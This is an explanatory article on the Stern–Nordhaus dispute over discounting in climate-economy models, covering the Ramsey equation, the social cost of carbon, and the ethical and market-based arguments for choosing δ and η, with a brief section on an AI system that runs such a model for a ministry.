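# The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over discounting: ethical choices inside climate-economy models and what they mean for AI analysts

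## How climate-economy models weigh the future

The Stern–Nordhaus dispute is a disagreement among economists over how much weight climate policy should give to people who will live decades or centuries from now. In October 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published the Stern Review, a report for the UK government, which concluded that strong, early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would cost far less than the damage they prevent. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, had worked on the same problem for years and recommended a much slower start. Both used climate-economy models, also called integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link economic growth, emissions, warming and damages. Stern's team used a model called PAGE, and Nordhaus used his own, DICE. According to the economist Cameron Hepburn in the magazine Resources, Stern's advice implied that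 greenhouse gas concentrations would peak at 450 to 550 parts per million, while most earlier economic studies let them climb to around 700. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus replied that the case for drastic immediate action depended decisively on how Stern weighed the future.

Climate-economy models weigh the future using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future consumption or money relative to the present. The analyst applies this rate to figures already adjusted for inflation. Stern used about 1.4 percent a year, on ethical grounds, and Nordhaus used roughly 5 or 6 percent, in line with market returns.

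### Inside the model

DICE is small enough to follow in full. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) gives the equations of the 2023 version, which runs in five-year steps from 2020.

The first block forecasts economic growth. Capital, labour and technology produce a single all-purpose good, which stands for everything people consume, including things without a market price such as health and leisure. The model takes population and technical progress from outside forecasts. It then calculates the emissions from production by multiplying output by an emissions intensity and subtracting the share that policy eliminates. Without new policy, the intensity initially falls by 1.5 percent a year.

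Some of each ton of carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air, and the share that stays grows as oceans and land absorb less. The extra gas traps heat and temperature rises after a lag, with 3.0 °C of eventual warming for every doubling of the concentration. Warming reduces the world's output, and in DICE the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, from 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C to 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus regard estimating this loss as one of the hardest parts of the subject. Half a percentage point of the 3.1 percent is their own judgement about harms that the published studies leave out.

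Cutting emissions also reduces output. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023), the working paper that preceded the article, sets this cost proportional to the share of emissions cut, raised to the power 2.6. Halving emissions therefore costs about a sixth as much as eliminating them. Eliminating them would have cost 11 percent of world output in 2020 and, with better technology, would cost 2.7 percent by 2100.

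Each generation thus has three uses for its income, according to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, a study that ran an earlier version of DICE. It can consume, which raises wellbeing now. It can invest in machines and buildings, which raises income later. Or it can pay for emission cuts, which reduce later damage. The model scores each possible path by adding up wellbeing over all the years of the run, and later wellbeing may count for less. A solver searches for the path of saving and emission cuts with the highest score. Some climate-economy models, such as PAGE, do not optimise in this way. An analyst enters an emissions path and PAGE calculates its consequences, but the analyst still has to add up costs and damages that fall in different centuries.

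Discounting enters the model at the final sum, not in the carbon cycle, the temperature equations or the damage estimates. In an optimising model it still affects everything else, because the solver chooses saving and emission cuts to maximise that sum. In the DICE-2023 runs, low discount rates even raise emissions in the early years, because a planner who cares more about later years also saves more, and the extra capital increases output.

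### The welfare sum and the Ramsey equation

Stripped of its refinements, the sum has this form:

W = Σ N(t) × U(c(t)) × e^(−δt), where U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, c(t) is their average consumption, and U turns consumption into wellbeing. When η equals 1, U is the logarithm of c.

Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly percentage by which the analyst marks down future wellbeing merely because it comes later. If δ is zero, a year of good life in 2126 counts as much as one in 2026, and if δ is 1 percent, it counts 37 percent as much. Nordhaus calls this the time discount rate and writes it as ρ.

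Inequality aversion, η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. Economists call it the elasticity of marginal utility. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar for the richer person adds half as much to total welfare as a dollar for the poorer one when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. When η is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it.

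The discount rate follows from these two numbers and from g, the yearly growth of consumption per person. Suppose that a project delivers one extra unit of goods in year t, which the people then alive share equally. Each of them gets 1/N(t) of a unit, and there are N(t) of them, so the size of the population cancels out. What remains is the extra wellbeing per unit of goods, which for this U is c(t)^(−η), times the weight on that year's wellbeing, e^(−δt). Dividing by the value of the same unit today, c(0)^(−η), gives the discount factor, the worth of a future unit measured in present units:

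R(t) = e^(−δt) × (c(t)/c(0))^(−η)

If consumption per person grows steadily at rate g, then c(t)/c(0) equals e^(gt), and the two exponentials merge:

R(t) = e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

Something that loses value at a constant yearly rate r has the factor e^(−rt). Hence

r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey equation, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Future goods count for less for two reasons. The analyst may care less about wellbeing simply because it comes later (δ), and later people will probably be richer and so gain less from each extra unit (η times g). In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves concludes from this equation that a small project raises total welfare, compared with consuming the money now, only if its return exceeds r.

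The published versions are more complex than this. In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus add one correction that lowers the rate over time, because growth is uncertain, and another that raises it, because investments in cutting emissions share some of the economy's risk. The second correction raises the starting rate from a risk-free 2 percent to 4.5 percent. Two rates are therefore comparable only if both include the risk adjustment or both leave it out.

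### Two ethical settings and one forecast

Dasgupta (2006), in a comment on the Stern Review within weeks of its publication, treated two of the three inputs, δ and η, as ethical matters. He described δ as the trade-off between the wellbeing of people now and that of future generations, given that the latter will exist only in the future. He tied η to a trade-off between people regardless of when they live. The third input, growth (g), is empirical. Mintz-Woo (2021) points out in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* that enough economic data could in principle settle its value, however poor present forecasts are.

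The line between fact and ethics is a little blurred for η. In *The Ethics of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, the moral philosopher John Broome separates two questions. One is how much less a household gains from a second bathroom than from its first, which is roughly a matter of fact. The other is whether a given improvement in someone's life matters less when that person is already well off, which measurement cannot settle. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, think it does, while utilitarians, who simply add up wellbeing, think it does not. A single η can reflect answers to both questions, so two analysts may disagree about it over facts, ethics or both.

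In the standard calculation, g is the growth rate of average consumption, as if everyone alive at a given date were equally well off. Greaves objects that the better-off people of today would bear most of the cost of emission cuts, while the poorest people of today and tomorrow would gain most from them. If those beneficiaries will be only slightly richer than the people who pay, the relevant growth rate is much lower than the average, which makes the discount rate much lower too, even though the forecast of g may be sound.

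Mintz-Woo gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5 percent for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3 percent for g. With growth at 2 percent, varying δ across its range changes the discount rate by 1.5 percentage points, while varying η across its range changes it by 7. Philosophers have nonetheless written far more about δ, and Mintz-Woo thinks they should correct this imbalance.

The discount rate alone therefore reveals little about anyone's ethics. A 2005 French government report, which Greaves lists, reached 4 percent with no pure time preference, an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent. An analyst who assumed the same growth but discounted future wellbeing by 2 percent a year and set η at 1 would also get 4 percent.

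### Discounting goods and discounting wellbeing

The most common confusion in the debate is to mistake a discount on goods for a discount on people. Stern discounted goods at 1.4 percent a year, so a dollar of goods a century away counts for about 25 cents. Of that 1.4 percent, 1.3 points come from expected growth (with η at 1) and only 0.1 from pure time preference. Wellbeing in 2106 therefore keeps 90 percent of the weight of wellbeing in 2006, not a quarter. The dollar counts for less mostly because its recipients, after a hundred years of growth at 1.3 percent, would be more than three and a half times as rich.

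Hepburn makes the same point in general form in Resources, arguing that even an analyst who refuses to discount wellbeing at all should discount goods as long as consumption keeps growing. If climate change or anything else made future people poorer than people today, g would be negative. With δ at zero, the discount rate would then also be negative, and a unit of goods would be worth more in the future than now.

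The claim that future people count as much as we do is an argument against a positive δ, but not against a positive r. Broome poses the ethical question about δ by asking whether the death of a ten-year-old a hundred years from now matters less than the death of a ten-year-old today. Pointing out that people will be richer doesn't answer this question, which is about a life rather than goods.

### A trillion dollars in a hundred years

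Small differences in r become very large ones over the periods that matter for climate, because the discount compounds. Broome's example in Scientific American is a trillion dollars' worth of goods that will arrive in a century. With continuous compounding its present value is a trillion times e^(−100r). At 1.4 percent the exponent is −1.4 and the result about $247 billion. At 6 percent, the rate Broome ascribes to Nordhaus, the exponent is −6 and the result about $2.5 billion. The same formula gives the values for other dates:

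| Years until the goods arrive | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $705 billion | $223 billion | 3 |
| 50 | $497 billion | $50 billion | 10 |
| 100 | $247 billion | $2.5 billion | 99 |
| 200 | $61 billion | $6 million | 9,900 |

Compounding once a year instead of continuously changes little (about $249 billion and $2.9 billion for the hundred-year case). Using 6 percent as Nordhaus's rate matters more. Greaves puts it at 5 percent, which makes the trillion dollars worth $6.7 billion. Stern's figure is then 37 times as large instead of 99, which is still enough to reverse most long-term decisions.

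A factor of three will only sometimes decide whether to build a bridge or a power station with a life of 25 years. Climate policy is unusual because the present generation has to pay for most of the cuts within a few decades, while most of the benefits arrive after a century or two, when the two columns differ most. Broome thinks the difference in rates is enough to explain why Stern and Nordhaus reached different conclusions.

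### The social cost of carbon

Governments mostly encounter these calculations as one number, the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more ton of emissions. In principle, an analyst can find it by running a climate-economy model twice, once with an extra ton in a given year and once without. The extra ton slightly changes consumption in every later year. The analyst discounts those changes back to the year of the emission and adds them up. A regulation passes a cost-benefit test if it prevents emissions for less than this amount per ton.

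A ton of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, so its estimated cost depends heavily on the discount rate. For a ton emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus find a cost of $32 at a constant rate of 5 percent, $87 at 3 percent, $176 at 2 percent and $485 at 1 percent. Different models agree fairly well when they use the same rate. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, used a separately built model and estimated $185 at a near-term rate of 2 percent, with a wide range of $44 to $413. The estimate also depends on expected policy. With their standard discounting, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 if present policies continue and $50 if the world follows the path that their model ranks best, because an extra ton does less harm in a cooler world.

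Units are a frequent source of error. Some authors quote the cost per ton of carbon and others per ton of carbon dioxide, so a reader can mistake one estimate for two that differ almost fourfold. A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, because carbon accounts for 12 of the molecule's 44 units of weight. Dividing a cost per ton of carbon by 3.67 therefore gives the cost per ton of carbon dioxide. Hepburn reports Stern's figure, on a path without new climate policy, as roughly $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, or a little over $310 per ton of carbon.

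### When an AI system runs the model

If a ministry asks an AI system for the social cost of carbon, the ministry is the system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it works. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, rather than pursue the right values as such. Such a system still faces the same choices as Stern and Nordhaus, because the welfare sum cannot be calculated without values for δ and η. If the ministry has specified neither, the system has to pick numbers or keep the model's defaults. Trying to do what the ministry wants does not determine these values, because the ministry may never have formed a view on either.

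## Stern's view: choose the discount rate openly on ethical grounds

In Stern's view, nobody can weigh the future without making an ethical judgement, so an analyst should state that judgement and argue for it. Economists call this the prescriptive approach, which sets δ and η by ethical argument. The descriptive approach sets them so that the model reproduces observed returns and savings. Stern's team rejected the descriptive approach for climate policy because market rates largely reflect people's impatience within their own lives, and no market shows how one generation, deciding together, should treat the next.

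### The headline and the settings behind it

Gordon Brown, then the UK's finance minister, commissioned the Review in July 2005 from Stern, who headed the Government Economic Service. Stern's team concluded that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing 5 to 20 percent of the world's consumption per person, "now and forever". They estimated that keeping greenhouse gases below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide would cost about 1 percent of world output a year.

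The 5 percent loss "now and forever" expresses an uneven stream of losses as one number. Most of the damage in the model comes much later, and Stern's team did not expect consumption to fall by 5 percent in 2006. They calculated total wellbeing in a world with climate change, then found the permanent percentage cut in consumption, starting immediately, that would lower wellbeing to the same level in a steadily growing world without climate change.

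The lowest figure, 5 percent, covers damage to goods with a market price and the risk of abrupt climate change. Adding harm to health and ecosystems raises it to about 11 percent. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) describe this as the central case in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*. Stronger natural feedbacks, such as forests and soils absorbing less carbon as they warm, add 3.6 percentage points. Giving extra weight to losses in poor regions adds about 6 more, bringing the total to about 20 percent.

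These results depend on Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent, with δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1. The team set δ above zero only because humanity might not survive. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about one in ten. Stern's δ is therefore a forecast, and people who share his ethics can still disagree about it. Dietz and colleagues mention the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation only an even chance of lasting the century. That implies a δ of 0.7 percent and, with the other settings unchanged, a discount rate of 2 percent. The economist Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, thinks the danger over the next two centuries is small enough to ignore and would set δ to zero.

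Stern's team ran PAGE repeatedly, drawing about 31 uncertain inputs from probability distributions, and averaged total wellbeing across the runs. They did not apply 1.4 percent to a stream of damages, because a discount rate measures the value of small changes along a given growth path, and severe climate damage would change the path itself. The 1.4 percent is the average rate their settings imply in a world without climate change. In runs where damage slows growth, the implied rate is lower. Years later, in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern still thought many economists misapplied standard discounting because they paid too little attention to the size of the potential damage.

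### Why the date of someone's life should not matter

The argument for setting δ, the rate of pure time preference, near zero has three premises. The first is that governments should judge a policy at least partly by how well people's lives go as a result. Nordhaus accepts this too, since his model also adds up wellbeing. The second is that anyone who counts one person's wellbeing for less than another's must point to a relevant difference between them. The third, and most disputed, is that living later is not in itself a relevant difference. If all three hold, equal wellbeing deserves equal weight whenever it occurs, and δ should be zero except for an allowance for the risk that nobody will be alive.

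The last premise has a long history. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Heal quotes, wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" from a universal point of view. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in the 1928 article that the Ramsey equation comes from. Heal compares such discounting to valuing the wellbeing of people in Asia differently from that of people in Africa.

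The words "in itself" matter because there are other reasons to discount the future. Later people may be richer than we are or may never exist, and we know less about how our actions will affect them. The welfare sum already accounts for these reasons, so an analyst who also raises δ because of them counts them twice.

Greaves reports two further arguments. In the first, a woman could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life then seems better, since it is better for her and worse for no one. But with a δ of 1 percent, a life delayed by a hundred years would have to contain 2.7 times as much wellbeing to count equally.

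The other argument concerns the past. If δ applies in both directions, then at 2 percent a year a death in 1926 was more than seven times as bad as the same death in 2026, which few people would accept. If δ applies only to the future, a planner's judgements change merely because time passes. At 2 percent, a planner in 2026 would refuse to give up one unit of wellbeing to provide two units in 2076, because those two are worth only 0.74 today. A planner with the same principles in 2076 would regret the refusal, and the first planner could have predicted this. Greaves adds that foreseeable regret is less serious than making a plan while knowing one will abandon it.

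In *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) write that if δ is 2 percent, someone born in 1972 has twice the ethical weight of someone born in 2007 with the same income. Stern repeated this argument in his 2008 lecture *The Economics of Climate Change*. Dietz and Stern add that a high δ encourages each generation to leave the cost of cutting emissions to the next.

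### How much should a generation save?

Dasgupta largely accepted a δ of 0.1 percent but objected to combining it with an η of 1, which he thought would require the present generation to save an absurd amount.

Imagine an economy in which capital earns a constant return r and nothing else raises output. With a capital stock of K, output is rK. On the path with the highest total wellbeing, the discount rate equals the return on capital, so the Ramsey equation makes consumption grow at g = (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same pace, which takes gK of new saving a year. Dividing this by output gives the share of income that people should save:

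s = gK / rK = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With a return of 4 percent and Stern's settings, the saving rate s is 3.9 divided by 4, or 97.5 percent. People would live on a fortieth of their output, and their consumption would take about 95 years to reach the level they could have enjoyed from the start by saving nothing. The UK was saving about 15 percent of its output at the time. Dasgupta concludes in *Accounting for well-being* that any settings with this implication must be wrong.

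Dietz and Stern replied that the result depends on leaving out technical progress. If better technology makes later generations richer anyway, saving does less to raise total wellbeing. The economist Brad DeLong had made the same point on his blog. The size of the effect can be seen in a textbook growth model where returns fall as capital accumulates, population is constant, capital earns a third of income, and technology raises consumption per person by g = 1.3 percent a year in the long run. The best long-run saving rate, after replacing worn-out equipment, is then one third of g/(δ + ηg).

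| η (with δ at 0.1%) | Best saving rate with a constant 4% return and no technical progress | Best long-run saving rate with technical progress of 1.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 31% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 16% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 11% |

Technical progress therefore removes the 97.5 percent saving rate, but it does not fully justify an η of 1. A saving rate of 31 percent is still about twice what the UK saved, and it applies to an economy with so much capital that the return has fallen to 1.4 percent. If societies can keep earning 4 percent, Stern's settings still imply that they should save much more than they do. Dietz and colleagues answer that nobody knows what returns will be over such long periods, and that private returns overstate the benefit to society because investors do not pay for the climate damage they cause.

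Dasgupta concluded from this kind of argument that η should be higher, while Nordhaus concluded that δ should be. In the economy without technical progress, raising η does more, because raising δ to 1.5 percent while leaving η at 1 still requires people to save 62.5 percent of their income. Raising η also fits the intuition better, because the intuition is about how to treat rich and poor, which is what η measures. Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it demands too much of rich people for the sake of the poor, but Greaves points out that in this case the sacrifice would benefit people who are already richer than those who make it.

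### A small loss in 2200

In his 2007 review, Nordhaus tested Stern's settings with a thought experiment in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1 percent forever, starting in 2200. The world can remove it with a single payment now. Under Stern's settings, the payment is worth making even if it takes 56 percent of one year's world consumption.

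Readers can check the figure by hand if they assume a constant population. With η at 1, losing 0.1 percent of consumption reduces wellbeing equally whether the loser is rich or poor. Growth therefore does not affect the result, and only δ reduces the weight of later years. With δ at 0.1 percent a year, an endless future counts as much as 1,000 undiscounted years. The 194 years from 2006 to 2200 account for 176 of these, which leaves 824 for the time after 2200. Losing 0.1 percent of consumption throughout that time lowers wellbeing by a total of 0.82 on the model's logarithmic scale. Giving up a fraction x of consumption for a single year lowers wellbeing by −ln(1 − x), which reaches 0.82 when x is 56 percent.

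The result is less shocking given that the loss, though tiny in any one year, lasts for many centuries. It is still hard to justify, because after 194 years of growth at 1.3 percent, the beneficiaries would be about twelve times as rich as the people who gave up more than half of a year's consumption for them. With η at 1, that difference in wealth has no effect, since losing a given percentage of income counts the same however rich people are. With η at 2 and δ still at 0.1 percent, the same calculation justifies giving up only about half a percent of a year's consumption. Raising δ to 1.5 percent and keeping η at 1 gives a similar answer, about 0.4 percent. The experiment therefore shows a problem with the combination of settings, but it doesn't show that future wellbeing should count for less.

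Dietz and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that their settings put a strong weight on distant damage and that the sum of wellbeing over an infinite future only just stays finite. PAGE stops in 2200, and the team assumed that impacts level off afterwards. On the same assumptions as in the wrinkle calculation, the years after 2200 carry 82 percent of the total weight, and damage is at its highest then. At least four-fifths of the headline "now and forever" loss must therefore come from a period that the model does not simulate.

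Dietz and Stern also base their case for action on nearer losses. They see some risk that damage will reach many tens of percent of world output by the middle of the next century. The wrinkle example also treats damage as certain, so it leaves out the risk that leads them to treat emission cuts as a kind of insurance.

### Special concern for people close to us

In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) question whether morality requires impartiality at all, whereas the dispute so far has been about how to be impartial. They criticise Stern's team for ignoring agent-relative ethics, the view that what people should do depends partly on their relationships. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's without believing that her child's life is worth more. Similarly, people alive today may care more about their contemporaries and children than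 about people in 2300. Beckerman and Hepburn trace this tradition to David Hume, think it probably matches public attitudes around the world, and conclude that it supports a positive δ.

The usual reply separates the value of an outcome from what people are obliged to do about it. Greaves reports that several philosophers, including Derek Parfit, accept that future wellbeing is just as valuable as ours but deny that we must always maximise the total. They would keep δ at zero and add a separate limit on how much a generation has to sacrifice. A defender of discounting can answer that the welfare sum is meant only to rank the options a society may reasonably choose, not to measure impartial value. The remaining question is whether a yearly discount is a sensible way to express partiality.

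Partiality toward those close to us is a rather poor justification for δ, because family feeling does not decline at a constant rate per year. Most of us have no personal tie to anyone who will live in 2200 or 2300, yet a δ of 1 percent gives the second group only 37 percent of the weight of the first. A person who takes relationships seriously would also have to ask whether compatriots count for more than foreigners alive today, and the standard calculation does not allow for that distinction. Partiality may well justify spending less on distant generations than an impartial total would demand, but it does not imply any particular value of δ.

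Dietz and Stern wrote that they had heard no serious ethical argument for a δ of 2 or 3 percent. This doesn't quite answer Beckerman and Hepburn, whose argument supports only some positive rate. The two critics see limits to the moral authority of market rates, but they also warn against relying on rates picked by elites or "philosopher kings". A small team of government economists is open to that criticism even when it explains its reasons.

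### The weak defence of η

Stern's team gave a substantial ethical argument for their choice of δ but justified an η of 1 mainly by saying that the value is fairly standard. Dasgupta complained that readers learned little about the disagreement among experts. He also noted that the economist William Cline had used much the same ethical settings in a 1992 book, which the Review did not mention. In his view, setting η to 1 means being nearly indifferent to how wellbeing is distributed.

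Choosing η is difficult because it measures aversion to inequality between generations, aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time, and aversion to risk. Dietz and colleagues admit that evidence on the three can conflict. A higher η reduces the value of benefits to richer descendants but gives more weight to model runs in which climate change leaves people poor. Dasgupta therefore thought that raising η could strengthen or weaken the case for action, and asked for calculations to show which.

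Stern's team published such tests in a postscript about a month after the Review appeared, and Dietz and colleagues later summarised the results for the central case. Raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the estimated loss from 10.9 percent of consumption to 3.4 percent. A higher η gives less weight to losses in richer later generations and more weight to bad outcomes, and in PAGE the first effect is larger. Keeping η at 1 and raising δ to 1.5 percent cuts the loss to 3.1 percent. Both reduced estimates are still well above the estimated 1 percent cost of action.

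Dietz and Stern also defended a low η directly, using a thought experiment about a leaky bucket. The government takes a dollar from one person to give to another with a fifth of the income, and some of the money is lost on the way. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer is worthwhile even if 96 percent is lost. Dietz and Stern consider such a strong preference for redistribution inconsistent with many decisions societies make today. They suggest testing values between 1 and 2, and expect most people to find 1 to 1.5 more relevant.

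The experiment also counts against the η of 1 that Stern's team chose, which makes the transfer worthwhile as long as no more than 80 percent leaks away. Few governments would accept that either. The argument also judges η by what societies do, a method the team refused to use for δ. A consistent prescriptive analyst would ask how much inequality we ought to tolerate, and might arrive at an η of 2 or more even if no existing tax system reflects it.

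Stern's team also argued that their conclusion never depended on δ and η alone. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) argue that the case for strong action needs both serious attention to risk and a serious weight on future generations. Dietz and Stern report that if analysts keep Stern's ethical settings but replace the range of possible outcomes with a single best guess, the loss falls from 10.9 to 3.5 percent. If analysts keep the full range but set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, the loss falls to 1.1 percent, about the same as the cost of action. With both changes it is 0.6 percent, which they agree is too low to justify strong cuts. They also report that a higher η combined with more severe climate damage gives results close to the original central case.

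## Nordhaus's view: take the discount rate from market returns

Nordhaus thought Stern's team had started from the wrong question. Money spent on emission cuts could instead fund factories, schools or medical research, which also benefit people who live later. A government that cares about the future therefore needs to know what these alternatives would earn, and markets provide evidence of that whatever the government's ethics.

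Nordhaus began studying the economics of climate change in the 1970s and built the first version of DICE around 1990. He shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026, aged 85, according to EconoTimes' *William Nordhaus, Nobel Laureate Who Modeled Climate's Economic Effects, Dies at 85* (2026). He wanted governments to put a price on carbon and disagreed with Stern mainly about how fast that price should rise. In his 2007 review he recommended a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and steep ones later.

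### What else the money could earn

Suppose a dollar spent on cutting emissions today prevents $20 of damage a hundred years from now. With continuous compounding, that is a return of 3 percent a year. At Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent, the $20 is worth almost $5 today, so the cut looks like an excellent investment. But if ordinary capital earns 5.5 percent a year after inflation, a dollar invested there grows to about $245 over the same period. People in 2126 would be better off with the $245 and the extra $20 of damage than with the cut.

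Even an analyst who sets δ to zero, giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare, should prefer the $245, as long as the people who suffer the damage receive it. Stern's ethics may give the present generation a reason to save more, but the extra saving should go to emission cuts only if those cuts earn more than the alternatives.

The ramp follows from the same reasoning. The cheapest cuts already earn more than the market return, so governments should make them now. Further cuts will earn that much later, because an extra ton does more damage in a larger and warmer economy. On the best path in the 2023 version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at $50 in 2020 and $125 in 2050. Until further cuts beat the market return, Nordhaus thought, most of the money would do more good in machinery, education and research, including research on low-carbon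 technology.

### The fiscal experiment

In his 2007 review, Nordhaus turned this comparison into an experiment with fiscal policy. A government cuts emissions, which lowers consumption today. It then borrows money and returns it to people, for example through lower taxes, until today's consumption is back where it was. Savers who buy the government's bonds have less left to invest in businesses, so later generations inherit less capital along with a cooler climate. Nordhaus asked whether those generations would consume more or less as a result.

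If the cuts earn more than the lost capital would have earned, later generations gain and the present one loses nothing, so nobody has to decide how much a person in 2126 matters. But in the example above, each dollar of cuts saves later people $20 and costs them $245. Cuts that are worthwhile only at Stern's rate would leave the people they are meant to help poorer.

Nordhaus's result depends on the assumption that emission cuts displace investment. If a carbon tax instead leads people to drive and fly less while they invest as much as before, later generations lose no capital and gain $20 for every dollar of consumption the present generation gives up. Whether that dollar is worth more to the present generation than $20 is to richer people a century later is an ethical question, and the answer depends on δ and η.

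The argument for investing elsewhere has a similar gap. Turning down the emission cut helps people in 2126 only if somebody invests the dollar and later generations keep reinvesting the proceeds. If they consume half of each year's return, the investment grows at 2.75 percent a year and reaches about $16 after a century, less than the $20 from the cut. The consumed half benefits earlier generations rather than the people who suffer the damage in 2126. If the present generation spends the dollar, people in 2126 suffer the damage without compensation. Even a fund that lasted a century would still have to pay the people harmed by warming, many of whom will live far from the owners of the capital.

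Nordhaus's review offers a partial answer by comparing generations to runners in a relay team, each of whom hands over a baton of capital without controlling what the next runner does with it. Emission cuts have the same problem, since a later generation can burn the coal that this one leaves in the ground. Distant generations may therefore receive less than intended from either capital or emission cuts, and how much less depends on politics and can't be inferred from market returns. The opportunity-cost argument is strongest when a government has already set money aside for the future and is deciding how to invest it. It is much weaker if the realistic alternative to cutting emissions is more consumption now.

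### Choosing δ and η together

In 2007 Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. With growth of about 2 percent, these give a discount rate of 5.5 percent, of which 4 points come from growth and 1.5 from pure time preference. Following the descriptive approach, he chose the two values together to match observed returns and saving, and did not defend either as an ethical truth.

Calibration served a practical purpose for Nordhaus, who wanted climate advice for the economy as it is. In a model like DICE, the solver also chooses how much people save, so with Stern's settings the model's climate advice would assume an enormous increase in saving that no government is planning.

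If an analyst takes r and g from data, the Ramsey equation leaves only one free choice between δ and η:

δ = r − ηg

Nordhaus uses the example of a 4 percent return and 1.3 percent growth. To match these figures, an analyst who sets δ to zero must set η to about 3, and one who sets η to 1 must set δ to 2.7 percent. Stern's values, a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 1, give a return of 1.4 percent instead of 4. Nordhaus could therefore accept a δ near zero if η rose to compensate, and one of the three DICE runs in his review uses such a pair.

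Data on saving do not show which pair is right. In the textbook growth model with technical progress, the best long-run saving rate depends on δ and η only through r, so every pair that matches the same return and growth implies the same saving rate, about 11 percent in Nordhaus's example. The pairs differ only when growth changes:

| δ | η | Discount rate at 1.3% growth | At 0.5% growth | If consumption shrinks by 0.5% a year |
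|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 4.0% | 1.5% | −1.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.9 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.7% | 1 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

This matters for climate policy because severe damage could slow or reverse growth. All three pairs fit today's market equally well, so analysts cannot determine from today's returns how much to spend on preventing such damage.

### "Government House" and the marine biologist

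Nordhaus also questioned whether Stern's team had the authority to choose a discount rate for the world. In his review, he accused them of "Government House" utilitarianism, a phrase associated with the philosopher Bernard Williams. It describes an elite that governs by utilitarian principles most of the population may not share, as a colonial governor might from his official residence. Nordhaus added that the team was perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

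A climate agreement needs the consent of countries such as China, Brazil and the United States, and Nordhaus expected their governments to compare its benefits with the returns on their other investments. A discount rate that British economists find ethically persuasive does not bind these governments or predict what they will sign. Nordhaus also listed ethical starting points that Stern's team could have chosen instead. One is that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited. Another, based on the philosopher John Rawls, is to make the poorest generation as well off as possible. If growth continues, the poorest generation is the present one, so by this principle it should consume more rather than save for its richer descendants.

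The colonial comparison is a little unfair. Critics of Government House utilitarianism usually have in mind rulers who hide their reasoning from the public, whereas Stern's team published its settings and its tests of them. But the objection about authority still holds, because publishing an argument for a δ of 0.1 percent doesn't mean the people affected agree with it.

Nordhaus claimed no moral authority for his model settings. In his 2007 review, he compared the economic modeller to a marine biologist. He and Barrage repeated the comparison in their 2023 working paper, writing that their approach does not defend the existing distribution of income between countries or generations, "just as a marine biologist normally makes no moral judgment" about what whales and minnows eat. The modeller takes existing incomes, saving and policies as given and looks for improvements in climate policy.

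The comparison with a biologist who studies feeding habits suits DICE best when economists use the model to forecast. According to the working paper, optimisation can either simulate how competitive markets behave or compare how policies affect welfare. The biologist's work resembles the simulation. Recommending a carbon price goes further, and it is disputed whether a calibrated discount rate can stay free of ethics when used for that purpose.

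### Which market return?

An analyst who wants to use the market's discount rate has to decide which one. Nordhaus himself cited returns after inflation of 2.4 percent a year on US Treasury bonds and 6.6 percent on US corporate capital. Over a century the difference is enormous, as the example of the $20 cut shows:

| Return on the alternative investment | What $1 becomes after 100 years | Gain or loss to later people if $1 goes to the cut instead |
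|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (Treasury bonds) | $11 | gain of $9 |
| 4% | $55 | loss of $35 |
| 5.5% (DICE in 2007) | $245 | loss of $225 |
| 6.6% (corporate capital) | $735 | loss of $715 |

Much of the gap between the two returns is a reward for risk. The Treasury will almost certainly pay its debts, while company profits fall in recessions, so investors demand a higher return on shares. The right benchmark for emission cuts depends on the futures in which they prevent the most damage. If those are futures where the economy has grown strongly and there is more to lose, the cuts carry risks similar to those of shares and should earn a similar return. If they are futures where people are poor, the cuts work as insurance, and it makes sense to accept a return even lower than that on bonds.

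Taxes account for another part. A company may earn 6.6 percent before tax and pass on much less to its shareholders. When emission cuts displace business investment, society loses the full 6.6 percent, including the tax revenue. When they displace consumption, the after-tax return is the better guide because it is what people receive for waiting. Barrage and Nordhaus call the right tax rate for long-term discounting a "vexing" issue, and DICE does not include the tax system.

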